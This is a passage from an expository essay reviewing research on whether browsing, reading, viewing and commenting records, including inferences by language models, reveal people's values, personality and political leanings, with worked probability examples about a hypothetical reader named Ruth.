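If site names are the main limitation, a program given the text people read should do better. The closest tests concern personality, which psychologists usually describe with the "Big Five" traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism and openness to experience. A trait describes how someone tends to think, feel and act, which may differ from what they consider important, but researchers measure both traits and values by questionnaire and face similar problems in predicting them.

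Sutton, Simchon and colleagues (2023), in *You Are What You Read*, recruited users of the discussion site Reddit who had commented on news articles (213 people) or short stories (more than 900). They used a type of program that learns which of a person's messages reveal the most about them. It had worked well on text people write, but when given the articles and stories, its predictions correlated with participants' questionnaire scores at only 0.06 on average.

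A correlation (r) runs from −1 to 1, where 0 means the predictions and the scores have no linear relation. If both follow bell curves, the program places a fraction 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π of people on the correct side of the median, which is 52% for r = 0.06.

The program reached about 0.32, or 60%, with the same participants' own comments, so the small number of people can't be the whole explanation. Sutton and colleagues point out that a comment usually has one author, whereas an article has many readers with different personalities. During training, the program therefore receives the same article repeatedly with a different correct answer each time. No article was especially informative, so the program ended up giving nearly equal weight to every article a person had read.

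Sutton and colleagues then labelled each article with the average personality of the participants who had commented on it, and trained a program to predict that average from the text. This worked much better, with correlations as high as 0.34. But the program was now predicting what kind of reader an article attracts rather than what a particular reader is like. An article about gun control may attract readers who are slightly more anxious on average and still have thousands of calm ones.

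Even 0.34 may be too high. The news dataset covered 19,609 articles but only 213 people, and some articles had only one reader. Sutton and colleagues appear to have split articles rather than people between training and testing. If so, the program could have done well partly by learning individual participants' favourite topics.

It is also unclear whether the commenters had read the articles. The researchers assumed they had, but headlines alone predicted personality about as well as full articles did, and people often comment on social media without reading.

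Simchon, Sutton and colleagues (2023), in *Online reading habits can reveal personality traits*, tried to get around the shortage of participants. They trained one program to predict personality from comments, using the questionnaire answers of 1,105 people, and it reached r = 0.33. They then used it to estimate the personalities of 10,050 other Reddit users, and trained a second program to predict those estimates from one story each person had commented on favourably. The second program reached r = 0.13.

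A correlation of 0.13 from a single story is not bad, but the target was another program's guess. That guess had a correlation of 0.33 with the questionnaire, so if the stories were linked to the questionnaire only through the guess, their correlation with it would be about 0.13 × 0.33, or 0.04. Sutton and colleagues found a similar correlation when they used questionnaires directly.

### Browsing and attitudes to immigration

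The test closest to Ruth's case comes from Germany. In *Predicting political attitudes from web tracking data*, Kirkizh, Ulloa and colleagues (2024) compared three months of browsing by 1,003 people, about 19 million page visits, with their answers to 15 questions. Three of these were about whether immigrants take jobs, whether they make crime worse, and whether Islam promotes violence more than other religions. Others were about climate change, the European Union, populism and democracy.

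Only two of the 15 predictions passed the initial test: interest in politics (r = 0.15) and support for a democratic system (r = 0.13). When Kirkizh and colleagues repeated the analysis with a stricter check, only interest in politics passed. The browsing records predicted attitudes to immigration weakly at best. For new people, the models also tended to make larger errors than simply predicting the average answer for everyone would have. They predicted age and gender considerably better.

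This is roughly what we should expect if a browsing record shows which subjects people follow but not which side they take. Kirkizh and colleagues note similar ambiguities elsewhere. Someone who books flights may be a cosmopolitan or a nationalist depending on where they go, and someone who visits job sites may be unemployed or may just like to keep an eye on the job market.

Their method was coarse, however. They grouped tens of thousands of websites into categories such as shopping, travel and news, which put the tabloid *Bild* and the broadsheet *Die Welt* in the same category. A program with data on which articles people opened might well have found more, though the Reddit results are a reason not to expect too much.

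### Likes, posts and advertisements

The best-known successes in this field come from Facebook Likes, which are public signs of approval and so leave less doubt about a person's motives than page visits do. Michal Kosinski and colleagues (2013) predicted the Big Five traits from Likes with correlations between 0.29 and 0.43, and separated Democrats from Republicans with an AUROC of 0.85. Wu Youyou and colleagues (2015) found that a program given 300 of a person's Likes judged their personality more accurately than their spouse did.

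Youyou and colleagues also tried to predict Schwartz's values, but according to Kalimeri and colleagues, the results were poor and appeared only in the supplement. Youyou's AUROC for political orientation was 0.63, far below Kosinski's 0.85, although both teams used Facebook Likes. Such differences are a reason to distrust any single figure for how revealing Likes are.

The more openly a person declares a view through a Like, the less a program has to infer. *Parsimonious Data* (2017) used Likes on posts by politicians and parties to predict how people intended to vote in a multiparty system, with 60 to 70% accuracy. That is useful for pollsters, but it means that some people who liked a party's posts planned to vote for another.

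Writing seems to reveal personality better than reading does, but early results show no such advantage for values. In 2014, Chen, Hsieh and colleagues used the words people wrote on social media to predict whether they scored above the median on each of Schwartz's broad groups of values. Their AUROCs were 0.56 to 0.61, about the same as Kalimeri and colleagues later got from the websites and apps people used.

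These programs had to learn from many labelled examples. *Value Faces* (2026) notes that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can make similar guesses from everyday digital traces without such examples. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users* (2023), GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 inferred the Big Five from Facebook status updates with an average correlation of 0.29. More recently, the University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell* described a study in which language models judged people's personality from their own words at least as accurately as close friends and family did.

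The following table uses the two formulas above to convert some of these results to a common scale, the share of people a program would put on the correct side of an even split.

| Study | Record | What the program predicted | Reported score | Correct side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalimeri and colleagues | Websites visited on a computer | Conservation | AUROC 0.63 | 59% |
| Kalimeri and colleagues | Phone apps | Universalism | AUROC 0.62 | 59% |
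| Kalimeri and colleagues | Phone apps | Gender | AUROC 0.90 | 82% |
| Kirkizh and colleagues | Categories of website | Interest in politics | r = 0.15 | 55% |
| Sutton and colleagues | Articles and stories read | Personality | r = 0.06 | 52% |
| Sutton and colleagues | Comments written | Personality | r ≈ 0.32 | 60% |
| Kosinski and colleagues | Facebook Likes | Personality | r = 0.29 to 0.43 | 59 to 64% |

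High scores on written text need checking because the text may state the answer outright. In *AI's personality-reading powers aren't always what they seem, study finds*, Dolan (2025) reports on research in which some models did well because writers had named their own personality type. Accuracy fell when the researchers removed these mentions.

Political allegiance is easier to detect. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to classify people as Republicans or Democrats from their posts on subjects other than politics. They report F1 scores, which for two groups of equal size are usually close to the share of correct answers. When they combined the model's most confident guesses about each person, it scored 0.685 for users of a debating site and 0.799 for Reddit users. On the debating site, it scored higher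 on posts about religion (0.742) than on posts about sport or music.

But the people in this study were unusually easy to classify. The debaters had chosen to state their party on their profiles, and the Reddit users were popular contributors to a conservative or a Democratic forum. Lee and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to people who are less willing to show their allegiance. *Predicting Political Ideology from Digital Footprints* (2022) reports 90.63% accuracy for economic ideology, based on activity in Reddit's non-political forums, but most newspaper readers don't join communities or talk in them as those Reddit users do.

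A language model can infer some things about people even from items they never chose. For *When Ads Become Profiles* (2025), Chen, Tag and colleagues collected more than 435,000 advertisements that Facebook had shown to 891 Australians. From the advertisements alone, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash inferred party preference, education and employment better than guesses based on census data, and at least as well as human judges. This was possible because Facebook had already tailored the advertisements to each user.

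The second of the five premises is false here because users did not choose the advertisements, but the prediction still works. A trace can therefore predict facts about a person without expressing anything they care about. The advertisements reflect Facebook's estimate of the person, and the language model recovers part of that estimate.

### Age in disguise

Some media habits that appear to indicate values may instead indicate age or location. In Kalimeri and colleagues' study, Snapchat use was one of the strongest predictors, counting towards openness to change and against conservation and tradition. It was also a leading sign that someone was between 18 and 24. Visits to the website of AARP, an American organisation for people over 50, counted towards security and against power. Using the app of Kroger, a supermarket chain with shops in only some parts of the United States, counted towards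 conformity but may partly indicate where people live.

Suppose that 65% of people over 49 are in the high half for conservation, and 35% of younger people are. These percentages are invented to show how well age alone could predict this value. Kalimeri and colleagues measured how well their program could tell the two age groups apart, and its AUROC was 0.86, which corresponds to about 78% correct. A program that detected only age, and called everyone who seemed older "high", would then be right about conservation 58% of the time (0.78 × 0.65 + 0.22 × 0.35), compared with about 59% for the real program.

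This doesn't prove that the real program relied on age, because the true percentages may be less lopsided. To find out, researchers could test whether browsing still predicts values among people of the same age, sex and region, or whether it improves on a prediction from those facts alone. Kalimeri and colleagues compared four kinds of input, none of which consisted of such facts.

The distinction matters for anyone whose values are unusual for their age. A 70-year-old who has campaigned against tradition all her life probably visits AARP's website for the same insurance offers as everyone else. If age explains the whole association between visiting the site and valuing tradition, once we know her age, the visit has a likelihood ratio of 1 and gives us no further evidence about whether she values tradition.

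The same objection applies to language models. Lee and colleagues found that GPT-4o was more confident about posts containing words such as "Tesla" or "Taylor Swift", which have become associated with one US party or the other. These associations help it guess correctly on average, but they describe how other people with similar tastes vote.

### When the questionnaire is the yardstick

The studies of values and personality above count a prediction as correct if it matches a questionnaire result, or the output of another program trained on such results. When a prediction and a questionnaire result differ, the error may be in the questionnaire result.

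Careless or inconsistent answers are part of this problem, but probably a small part. In Kalimeri and colleagues' data, people answered the questions about achievement very consistently (0.86 on a scale where 1 is perfect) and those about tradition much less so (0.60). Yet computer browsing predicted achievement slightly worse than tradition (0.56 against 0.58). If inconsistent answers were the main obstacle, achievement should have been far easier to predict.

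Consistent answers can still be wrong. In *Values in Words* (2015), Boyd and colleagues found that people's answers to values questionnaires were only loosely tied to their everyday behaviour. They compared the questionnaires with what people wrote about their values in their own words, and thought the free writing was more promising. If a man rates helping others as extremely important but has never helped anyone, a program that reads his records may be right to place him in the low half for that value, but it will be counted as mistaken because his answer disagrees.

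So a low score could understate what the records reveal, but a high score could also be misleading. If people of a certain background tend to exaggerate their generosity, a program can raise its score by detecting that background and predicting the exaggeration.

Checking inferred values against something other than a questionnaire doesn't necessarily help. In *The Neighborhood*, Yu, Símon and Wilson had GPT-4o profile more than 250 people from their posts, likes and follows on a simulated social network, then asked them how accurate the profiles were. More active participants rated their profiles as more accurate. But people are poor judges of such profiles because they readily accept vague or flattering descriptions. Detecting values in written text poses a related difficulty. *Whose Values?* (2025) criticises researchers for assuming that each passage has one correct label, when readers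 can reasonably disagree about which value it expresses.

A third source of evidence would be more useful. Researchers could follow the same people for a year and record what they gave to charity, which causes they volunteered for, and what they chose after taking time to think. If browsing records predicted these things better than the questionnaire did, or improved its predictions among people of the same age and background, that would be good evidence that the records contain information about values missing from people's answers.

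### Groups and individuals

Suppose a program as accurate as the best ones at predicting values sorts 10,000 people and puts 5,000 in the high half for universalism. About 2,950 of those 5,000, or 59%, belong there. With so many people, a researcher can be confident that the share is within a point or two of 59%, but can be only 59% sure that any one of them belongs in the high half.

Such a program can be well worth using. A refugee charity that wrote to those 5,000 people instead of 5,000 chosen at random would reach about 450 more people who are high on universalism. The 2,050 letters sent to people who aren't would cost some postage and do little harm. Kalimeri and colleagues have such uses in mind when they suggest that predictions could help with interventions "at the population scale".

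Schwartz's theory of values grew out of comparisons between populations. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025), which studies values in online communities, describes the theory as a tool for studying populations rather than individuals. That is a slight overstatement, since psychologists also use Schwartz's questionnaire to compare individuals, but a community's average values are much easier to estimate than one member's.

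An assistant writing to the council about the hotel on Ruth's behalf would be in a different position from the charity. If it relied on the same verdict, it would misjudge about 41 of every 100 people it wrote for, and each of them might face the consequences of the letter. Judging the other 59 correctly wouldn't excuse its mistake about Ruth.

Averaging over a large group tends to cancel out random errors, but not errors that come from inferring values from age or region. If the program treats older people as low on universalism, it will underestimate that value in every retirement village it is applied to, and a charity that uses the estimates to decide whom to write to will leave out the same people each time.

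## What was chosen, what was clicked on impulse and what was only shown

A count of visits gives the same weight to a page someone searched for by name as to one they opened because of a tempting headline. Searching involves more choice, and traces that involve more choice are generally better evidence of what a person wanted. The following table orders seven common traces from least choice to most.

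| Trace | What the person did | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| An advertisement served | Opened a page | An advertiser paid to reach people of that age |
| An autoplayed video | Let it run | They had fallen asleep |
| A click from a feed | Picked one of the items on the screen | The other items were worse |
| A search | Thought of the subject and typed it in | A colleague had just mentioned it |
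| A subscription | Agreed to receive more | They forgot to cancel |
| A purchase | Gave up money | It was a present |
| A deliberate rereading | Went back, knowing what was there | They had an exam |

This order is rough, because buying something with one click may take less thought than a search, and a subscription that renews itself may reflect a single decision made years ago. A deliberate act can also conflict with a person's values, as when Frankfurt's unwilling addict buys the drug. But people rarely buy or reread something by accident, whereas they see advertisements all day without choosing to.

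### Advertisements: prediction without choice

Chen and colleagues had a language model profile Australian Facebook users from the advertisements they were shown, and found that these can reveal a lot about a person who didn't choose them. When its instructions included a note about Australian culture, the model picked the correct party category out of five for 41.6% of users, compared with about 20% for random guesses weighted by national figures. The model identified gender correctly for 76% of users, but did hardly better than chance on income.

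The party result is less impressive than it looks. Guessing the country's most popular party for every volunteer would have been right only 3% of the time, so the volunteers were politically unusual. Guessing the most popular party among the volunteers might have scored well above 20%. On a measure that gives every party equal weight, the model scored 26% and the weighted guesses scored 16%.

Chen and colleagues predicted party preference and demographic facts, which are not values. Suppose Facebook shows Ruth advertisements for a refugee charity because women of her age in her town often give to it. A model that infers from them that Ruth cares about refugees may well be right, but the advertisements reflect only her age, sex and where she lives. In practice, Facebook also uses people's clicks to choose advertisements, so some of those Ruth sees may reflect her own choices, but nobody could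 tell which ones from the advertisements alone.

### The other items on the screen

When Ruth clicks on a story, she is making a choice, but we can't interpret it without knowing what else she could have clicked on. If the newspaper's home page offered her stories about the hotel, a burst water main and the football results, her click on the hotel story shows that she preferred it to the other two. It doesn't show whether she would have preferred it to a report from a refugee camp, because the page didn't have one. A browsing history includes the click but usually not the rest of the page.

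How easy the item was to find also matters. Suppose that 20% of the newspaper's readers care strongly about refugees. When the hotel story is at the top of the home page, 60% of these readers and 45% of the others open it. The likelihood ratio is 1.3, and opening the story raises the probability that a reader cares strongly from 20% to 25%. A month later, the story has dropped off the home page and readers have to search for it. Now 6% of the readers who care strongly open it, compared with 1% of the others. The ratio is 6, and opening the story raises the probability from 20% to 60%.

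Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, measured how much placement matters on Netflix, where all of them had worked as employees or contractors. They used 35 days of viewing in early 2025 by about two million American users, who had some 7,000 titles to choose from. Their model gives each title a score, v, for each viewer. The score is the viewer's taste for the title, plus a bonus if Netflix recommended it. The chance that the viewer watches title j on a given day is

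P(j) = e^v(j) ÷ (1 + the sum of e^v over all titles)

where the 1 stands for watching nothing. A film that suits a viewer well but gets no recommendation can have the same score as a mediocre film with a large bonus. The viewing record alone therefore can't separate taste from placement.

Zielnicki and colleagues could separate them because Netflix varies some of its recommendations at random, so similar viewers see different home pages. They tested the model with an experiment on eight groups of about a million users each, making some kinds of title more prominent and others less. The model's predictions of how viewers would switch between titles correlated at 0.86 with how they actually switched.

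Recommending a title to an average viewer nearly tripled the chance that they would watch it. According to the model, viewing would fall by 16% if Netflix recommended titles at random, by 12% if it recommended the most popular titles to everyone, and by 4% if it used a basic version of its method from ten years earlier.

Netflix viewers who get a recommendation for a title are much more likely to watch it than the average viewer would be without one. Zielnicki and colleagues split this gap into three parts. They attribute 51.3% of it to Netflix picking people who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 6.8% is the effect a recommendation would have on any viewer. The remaining 41.9% arises because the people Netflix picks respond more strongly to the recommendation than others would.

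Watching a recommended film is therefore evidence of taste, since most of the gap comes from Netflix finding the right people, but nearly half of the gap would disappear without the recommendation. Netflix also chose the film based on what the viewer had watched before, so some of the evidence is already in the viewing history. A program that counts the earlier films and the recommended one as independent signs of the same taste makes the same mistake as one that counts ten articles from a single magazine subscription separately.

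### What Twitter showed and what its users wanted

Netflix viewers have to choose something to watch, but social media companies also learn from behaviour that takes less thought. In April 2023, Twitter ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replying, retweeting and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter's algorithm produced a feed that users wanted. A feed might be angry only because the user follows angry people, so they compared the tweets the algorithm selected with the latest tweets from the accounts each user followed.

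The researchers recruited 806 American users between 11 and 27 February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had selected for each person, covering the page so the person couldn't see them yet. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from the accounts the person followed. Participants then rated these tweets in random order. For each tweet, they judged the author's emotions, reported their own, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. If a tweet was political, they also rated its leaning, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and how it made them feel about each side.

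The table gives the main differences between the two feeds in standard deviations (SD), which measure how widely the ratings varied. Psychologists usually call a difference of 0.2 SD small and 0.5 SD medium.

| What participants rated | Algorithm's feed compared with latest tweets |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
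| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 SD |
| Hostility to the other side (out-group animosity) | +0.24 SD |
| Reader's own anger | +0.27 SD |
| Reader's own happiness | +0.12 SD |
| Reader's feelings about political opponents | −0.17 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets | +0.06 SD |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 SD |

The results were similar when GPT-4 judged the tweets' content instead of the participants.

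When Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users about the algorithm's feed, they liked its tweets only slightly more overall and liked its political tweets less. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the site with that feed, so time on the site can overstate how much they prefer it. Replies can mislead too. A user who replied to six furious political tweets in one evening may not have seen many calm ones, so the replies may not reflect what that user would choose to read.

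Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each person from the same twenty or so tweets, choosing the ten the person most wanted to see. They had not planned this analysis in advance. The tweets in the new feed expressed more happiness and less anger, partisanship and hostility than those in the algorithm's feed. The new feed was less partisan almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the reader's opponents. It contained less hostility towards the reader's own side than the algorithm's feed did, but about as much towards the other side.

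People's considered choices are not necessarily more generous than their impulsive ones. These users removed attacks on themselves and kept attacks on their opponents, which suggests that some partisan hostility is deliberate. But the researchers had few tweets to choose from, and the algorithm had picked about half of them. Users might have welcomed polite tweets from the other side if there had been more. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply and readers did not see more tweets from their own side.

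The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. They also rated every tweet, including ones they would normally have scrolled past.

### Accounts that people follow because of the feed

Milli and colleagues treated following an account as a person's own choice, though they acknowledged that the algorithm also influences whom people follow. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) measured this influence after Twitter became X. In the summer of 2023, the researchers randomly assigned American users to the algorithm's feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study.

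The algorithm's feed contained about 20% more conservative posts, 27% more posts from political activists and 58% fewer posts from news organisations than the chronological feed did. Some of this difference comes from accounts that users don't follow. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) points out that X's "For You" feed draws on a wider pool of posts than its "Following" feed, so differences between them reflect more than the order of posts.

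People who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more likely to follow conservative activists. Their chronological feeds then contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Some of these users would not have followed those accounts without the algorithm, even though following an account looks like a deliberate choice.

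People who switched to the algorithm also became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. Their party allegiance didn't change. Moving from the algorithm to the chronological feed had no comparable effect, probably because people kept following the accounts they had found through the algorithm. Another possible explanation, which Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge, is that people who had originally chosen the chronological feed differ from other users in ways the study didn't measure.

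Evidence that feeds change what people see is stronger than evidence that they change what people think. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) describes an earlier Twitter trial with about two million users, in which the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources. On Facebook and Instagram, replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one had no detectable effect on political attitudes. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026) cites another Facebook study in which showing people fewer posts from like-minded sources didn't measurably change their attitudes either. A feed can therefore make someone's record look more partisan or more conservative even if it doesn't change their opinions.

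### Google showed less partisan news than people chose

*Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search* (Robertson, Green and colleagues, 2022) found that partisan records come more from people's own choices than from algorithms, contrary to what these studies might suggest. During the 2018 and 2020 American elections, the researchers recorded which results Google showed to several hundred volunteers, which results the volunteers clicked on, and which sites they visited in general.

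They scored each news site from −1 (shared on Twitter only by Democrats) to 1 (shared only by Republicans). Then they compared the average scores of strong Republicans and strong Democrats.

| | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| News that Google showed | 0.062 | 0.037 |
| Results that people clicked on | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| All the news sites people visited | 0.206 | 0.134 |

Google showed the two groups much the same news, but the sources the volunteers chose differed more. Differences in what people searched for, their age and their background largely explained the small gap in what Google showed. Milli and colleagues cite similar findings about YouTube, where people often reach extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites rather than recommendations.

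This is good evidence, with limits, that choices reveal more about people than exposure does. A search engine responds to a question the user typed, so it can steer people less than a feed can. People's overall browsing could also include pages they reached through Facebook or Twitter, so an algorithm may have influenced some of those visits.

Even the largest gap, 0.206, is only about a tenth of the whole scale, roughly the distance between two left-wing publications, *Salon* and *Jacobin*. If strong partisans on opposite sides differ this little in their average news source, the names of the sites someone visits will often be poor evidence of which side they are on.

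### Films for later and films for tonight

People also choose differently for the future than for the present. Milkman, Rogers and Bazerman (2009), in *Highbrow Films Gather Dust*, studied 4,474 customers of Quickflix, an Australian company that rented DVDs by post. For a flat monthly fee, customers could keep three discs at home for as long as they liked. They listed the films they wanted in advance, but decided what to watch after the discs arrived.

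Milkman and colleagues had volunteers rate 500 films as "should" films, which offer mainly long-term benefits, or "want" films, which offer mainly immediate ones. They used these ratings to estimate scores for the rest of the catalogue. *Kokoda Frontline*, a 1942 wartime documentary, had the highest score, and *Alien vs. Predator* had one of the lowest.

Over four months and 101,545 rentals, customers kept "should" films longer. The model predicted that the same customer would keep *Kokoda Frontline* 17% longer (about a day and a half) than *Alien vs. Predator*. When customers rented two films in succession, they returned the second one first 13.3% of the time if the first was more of a "should" film than the second, and 11.3% of the time if it was less of one.

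These effects are small, and the study's title makes them sound larger. The company knew when discs came back but not whether anyone had watched them, so the study doesn't show that people left highbrow films unwatched. People may also have kept documentaries longer because they were waiting for a free evening. Milkman and colleagues think procrastination is the better explanation, because the delay shrank as customers gained experience, and it shouldn't have if waiting had been sensible all along.

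The pattern is of little use for judging one customer. Among those with enough rentals to analyse separately, only 55% tended to keep "should" films longer. The volunteers who rated the films were also American, with an average age of 25, and customers may have seen the same films differently. A retired Australian soldier, for example, may have been eager to watch *Kokoda Frontline*.

Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, avoided this last problem by asking people about their own preferences. They showed 898 people posts about 52 news articles and asked whether they would read each article now or save it for later. They also asked how much people actually wanted to read each article and how much they would ideally want to. The researchers then trained programs to predict both preferences from the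 choices to read or save.

They then tested the programs on 6,488 new people, recommending one article to each. For 2,504 of them, the programs for actual and ideal preferences would have picked different articles. For example, the program for ideal preferences was more likely to pick an article about personal finance, and the program for actual preferences was more likely to pick one about a paternity scandal.

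In this group, 52% of people chose to read the article they actually wanted, and 40% chose the one they ideally wanted. Everyone then had to read their article. On a seven-point scale, people enjoyed the actual choice more (4.02 against 3.52), but felt better off after reading the ideal one (3.91 against 3.20) and thought their time was better spent (4.26 against 3.87).

A company that counted only clicks would therefore have recommended the paternity scandal, even though readers thought it a worse use of their time. But the clicks and saves also contained information about people's ideals. The programs could extract it only because the researchers had first asked several hundred people what their ideals were. Asking people is one way to tackle what Kleinberg and colleagues call the inversion problem.

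Companies that don't ask people what they value will tend to learn about their impulses instead. Lerman (2026) argues in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* that fast, emotional reactions are more frequent than considered ones and vary less from person to person. This makes them easier to predict, so a program rewarded for accurate predictions will concentrate on them.

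### Which record is closer to a person's values

Most people have both an aspirational record of things they saved, borrowed or queued for later, and an impulsive record of things they watched or clicked on at the time. If a value is something a person endorses on reflection, the aspirational record should be closer to it, because people usually reflect at least a little when they choose for later. In a study by Khambatta and colleagues, readers also felt that articles chosen to match their ideals did them more good.

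But adding a documentary to a queue takes almost no effort, and people may do it because they want to be the kind of person who watches documentaries, or because they think educated people ought to. The same wish could affect what they say afterwards. Someone who believes that serious articles are good for them may report feeling better off after reading one, whether or not they are.

Unplanned behaviour can also express a value. A father who saves essays about economics but spends every evening watching cartoons with his daughter may value her company more than economics, and might say so if asked. In that case, a program that treated the saved essays as evidence of his real values and the cartoons as a lapse would be wrong.

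The two records are most informative together, over a long period. *Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) suggests that algorithms could better match what people think they themselves should do if they considered behaviour over a longer time. If someone saves articles about prisons for three years and reads none of them, the subject probably matters less to them than the saved list suggests. The list is much better evidence that they care about the subject if they read most of the articles and gave up other things to do so.

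Giving something up helps to show how a person ranks their values, which saving an article does not. Ruth's library loan shows only that she thought she might like to read about the Quakers. Giving up several free evenings to finish the book would be better evidence of what matters to her than either the loan or her night with the yachts.

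## Reading and watching what one dislikes

People also spend free evenings on things they detest. Hate-reading means choosing to read or watch something because one dislikes or opposes it. A hate-reader may search for an article by name and read all of it.

World Wide Words, a website about English usage, reports that online commentators trace the word "hate-watching" to a 2012 *New Yorker* article by Emily Nussbaum about *Smash*, a television drama set on Broadway. Unlike people who merely dislike a programme, hate-watchers see every episode so that they can keep complaining about it.

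Suppose Ruth's local newspaper has a columnist who attacks the hotel plan every Thursday. Five people who never miss the column might have very different reasons for reading it:

- A retired teacher reads it to be angry with the columnist. She is a hate-reader, and probably holds values opposed to the ones the column expresses.
- A plumber enjoys the column's spite and wishes he didn't. For him it is a guilty pleasure, which reveals a taste that he doesn't endorse.
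- A student reads the worst sentences aloud to her flatmates. Her reading is ironic, and says something about her sense of humour but almost nothing about her view of refugees.
- A campaigner for the hotel wants to know what the other side will argue next. He may feel no hatred at all, but he cares enough about the plan to keep watch on its opponents.
- A council press officer reads it because her job requires it. If she changed jobs, she would stop.

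Viewers move between these categories. The Society Pages describes interviews by Charles Allan McCoy and Roscoe Scarborough with people who watched television they considered trashy. Some watched ironically, but many switched between ways of watching. The Conversation's *The guilty pleasure of watching trashy TV* contrasts ironic viewers, who revel in how bad a programme is, with guilty ones, who mostly say they can't help themselves. A professor who watched *Judge Judy* compared watching it to slowing down to look at a car crash.

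People's explanations for watching what they dislike may not be accurate. Stanoeva's *Hate Watching Trash TV* lists several critics' accounts of hate-watching, one of which is that hate-watchers like bad television and refuse to admit it.

### The confrontation effect

People's media habits can also reflect hostility when they weren't looking for something to hate. Daniel Mochon and Janet Schwartz (2024) found that people sometimes engage more with posts that contradict their political views than with posts that support them, although people usually prefer news they agree with. They call this the confrontation effect. Dolan (2024) describes their experiments in *The confrontation effect revealed*.

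In the first three studies, Mochon and Schwartz bought Facebook advertisements aimed at liberals and conservatives. The posts argued for or against gun control, Obamacare (the 2010 American health insurance law) and Donald Trump. On all three subjects, people were more likely to click and comment on posts they disagreed with. Liberals, for example, engaged more with posts supporting Trump than with posts criticising him. Mochon said that people were four times as likely to engage with a post they disagreed with in some situations, so this figure reflects the stronger results, not the average.

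More than 500,000 Americans saw the posts in these experiments, according to Tulane University's *Rage clicks*. But Facebook's software helps decide which members of a target group see an advertisement. Donati and Song (2026) warn in *The Influence of the Vocal Few* that it can learn from early responses and show different versions to different kinds of people. Some of the difference between posts could therefore come from who saw them.

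The online experiments avoid this problem because the researchers controlled who saw which post. In one experiment, 1,001 people saw one tweet in favour of vegetarianism and one against it. They were more likely to comment on the tweet that conflicted with their diet, and meat-eaters who replied to the pro-vegetarian tweet often expressed anger or disgust.

Mochon and Schwartz showed 802 people tweets about COVID-19 vaccines. They asked some whether they wanted to comment and others whether they wanted to see more from the same source. Disagreeing with a tweet made people more willing to comment but less willing to see more from its source.

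Two experiments tested when disagreement most increases engagement. On Facebook, posts calling for action on gun control drew more engagement from opponents than posts that gave information. In an online experiment with 803 people, disagreement led people to comment more on vaccines but not on smartphone brands.

In the last experiment, 400 people read tweets by Joe Biden or Donald Trump. Those who could comment on a tweet they disagreed with ended up less outraged than those who couldn't. Some people may therefore comment partly to feel better. A summary in OBHDP (2024), the journal that published the research, defines outrage as a mixture of anger and disgust that involves condemning other people.

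The researchers chose which posts to show people in these experiments, so the participants were not strictly hate-readers, who keep returning to content they dislike. Mochon told Dolan that outrage often leads people to interact with content they would prefer to avoid. But a program that only counts comments would count an angry comment from either group the same way.

### When a comment is evidence against support

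Suppose a charity posts a message in favour of the hotel plan, and 500 supporters and 500 opponents of the plan see it. If 1% of the supporters and 4% of the opponents comment, the post gets 5 comments from supporters and 20 from opponents. The likelihood ratio for support is 1/4, so learning that someone commented should lower the probability that they support the plan from 50% to 20%.

Now suppose a program assumes that supporters are the ones who comment four times as often. It would raise the probability that a commenter is a supporter to 80%. This is worse than ignoring comments, which would leave the probability at 50%.

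More data would make the program more confident in the wrong answer. If someone commented on two such posts, and the comments were independent given the person's side, the correct probability of support would be about 6%, but the program would estimate 94%. An assistant that relied on it would tell the council that some of the plan's fiercest opponents were in favour.

Most people would probably make the same mistake as the program. ERIM's *Outrage Drives Online Users to Engage with Ideology Inconsistent Political Content*, a summary of a talk about the Facebook experiments, reports that people fail to predict how outrage affects engagement.

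Correcting the program requires comparing how supporters and opponents respond to the same post. Mochon's figure of four comes from comparing how people respond to posts they agree with and posts they disagree with. The two comparisons give the same ratio only if both sides are equally talkative, so simply reversing the program's assumption and using Mochon's figure won't reliably correct it.

Suppose opponents of the hotel are half as likely as supporters to comment on a post they agree with, but each side is still four times as likely to comment on a post it disagrees with. On a post in favour of the plan, 1% of supporters and 2% of opponents comment, so a comment lowers the probability that its writer supports the plan from 50% to only 33%. On a post against the plan, 4% of supporters and 0.5% of opponents comment, so a comment raises that probability from 50% to 89%.

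The mix of people who see the post matters too. If 90% of the original 1,000 people support the plan, 9 supporters and 4 opponents will comment. Commenting is still evidence that a person opposes the plan, but about 69% of the commenters support it.

### Different platforms, different signs

Real comment sections vary in this way. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026), in *F\*\*\* You Biden*, studied more than 1.8 million direct replies to partisan posts on X during the 2024 American election and used a language model to infer which party each replier supported.

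| | Replies from Republicans | Replies from Democrats | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democratic posts | 66% | 23% | 11% |
| Republican posts | 58% | 29% | 13% |

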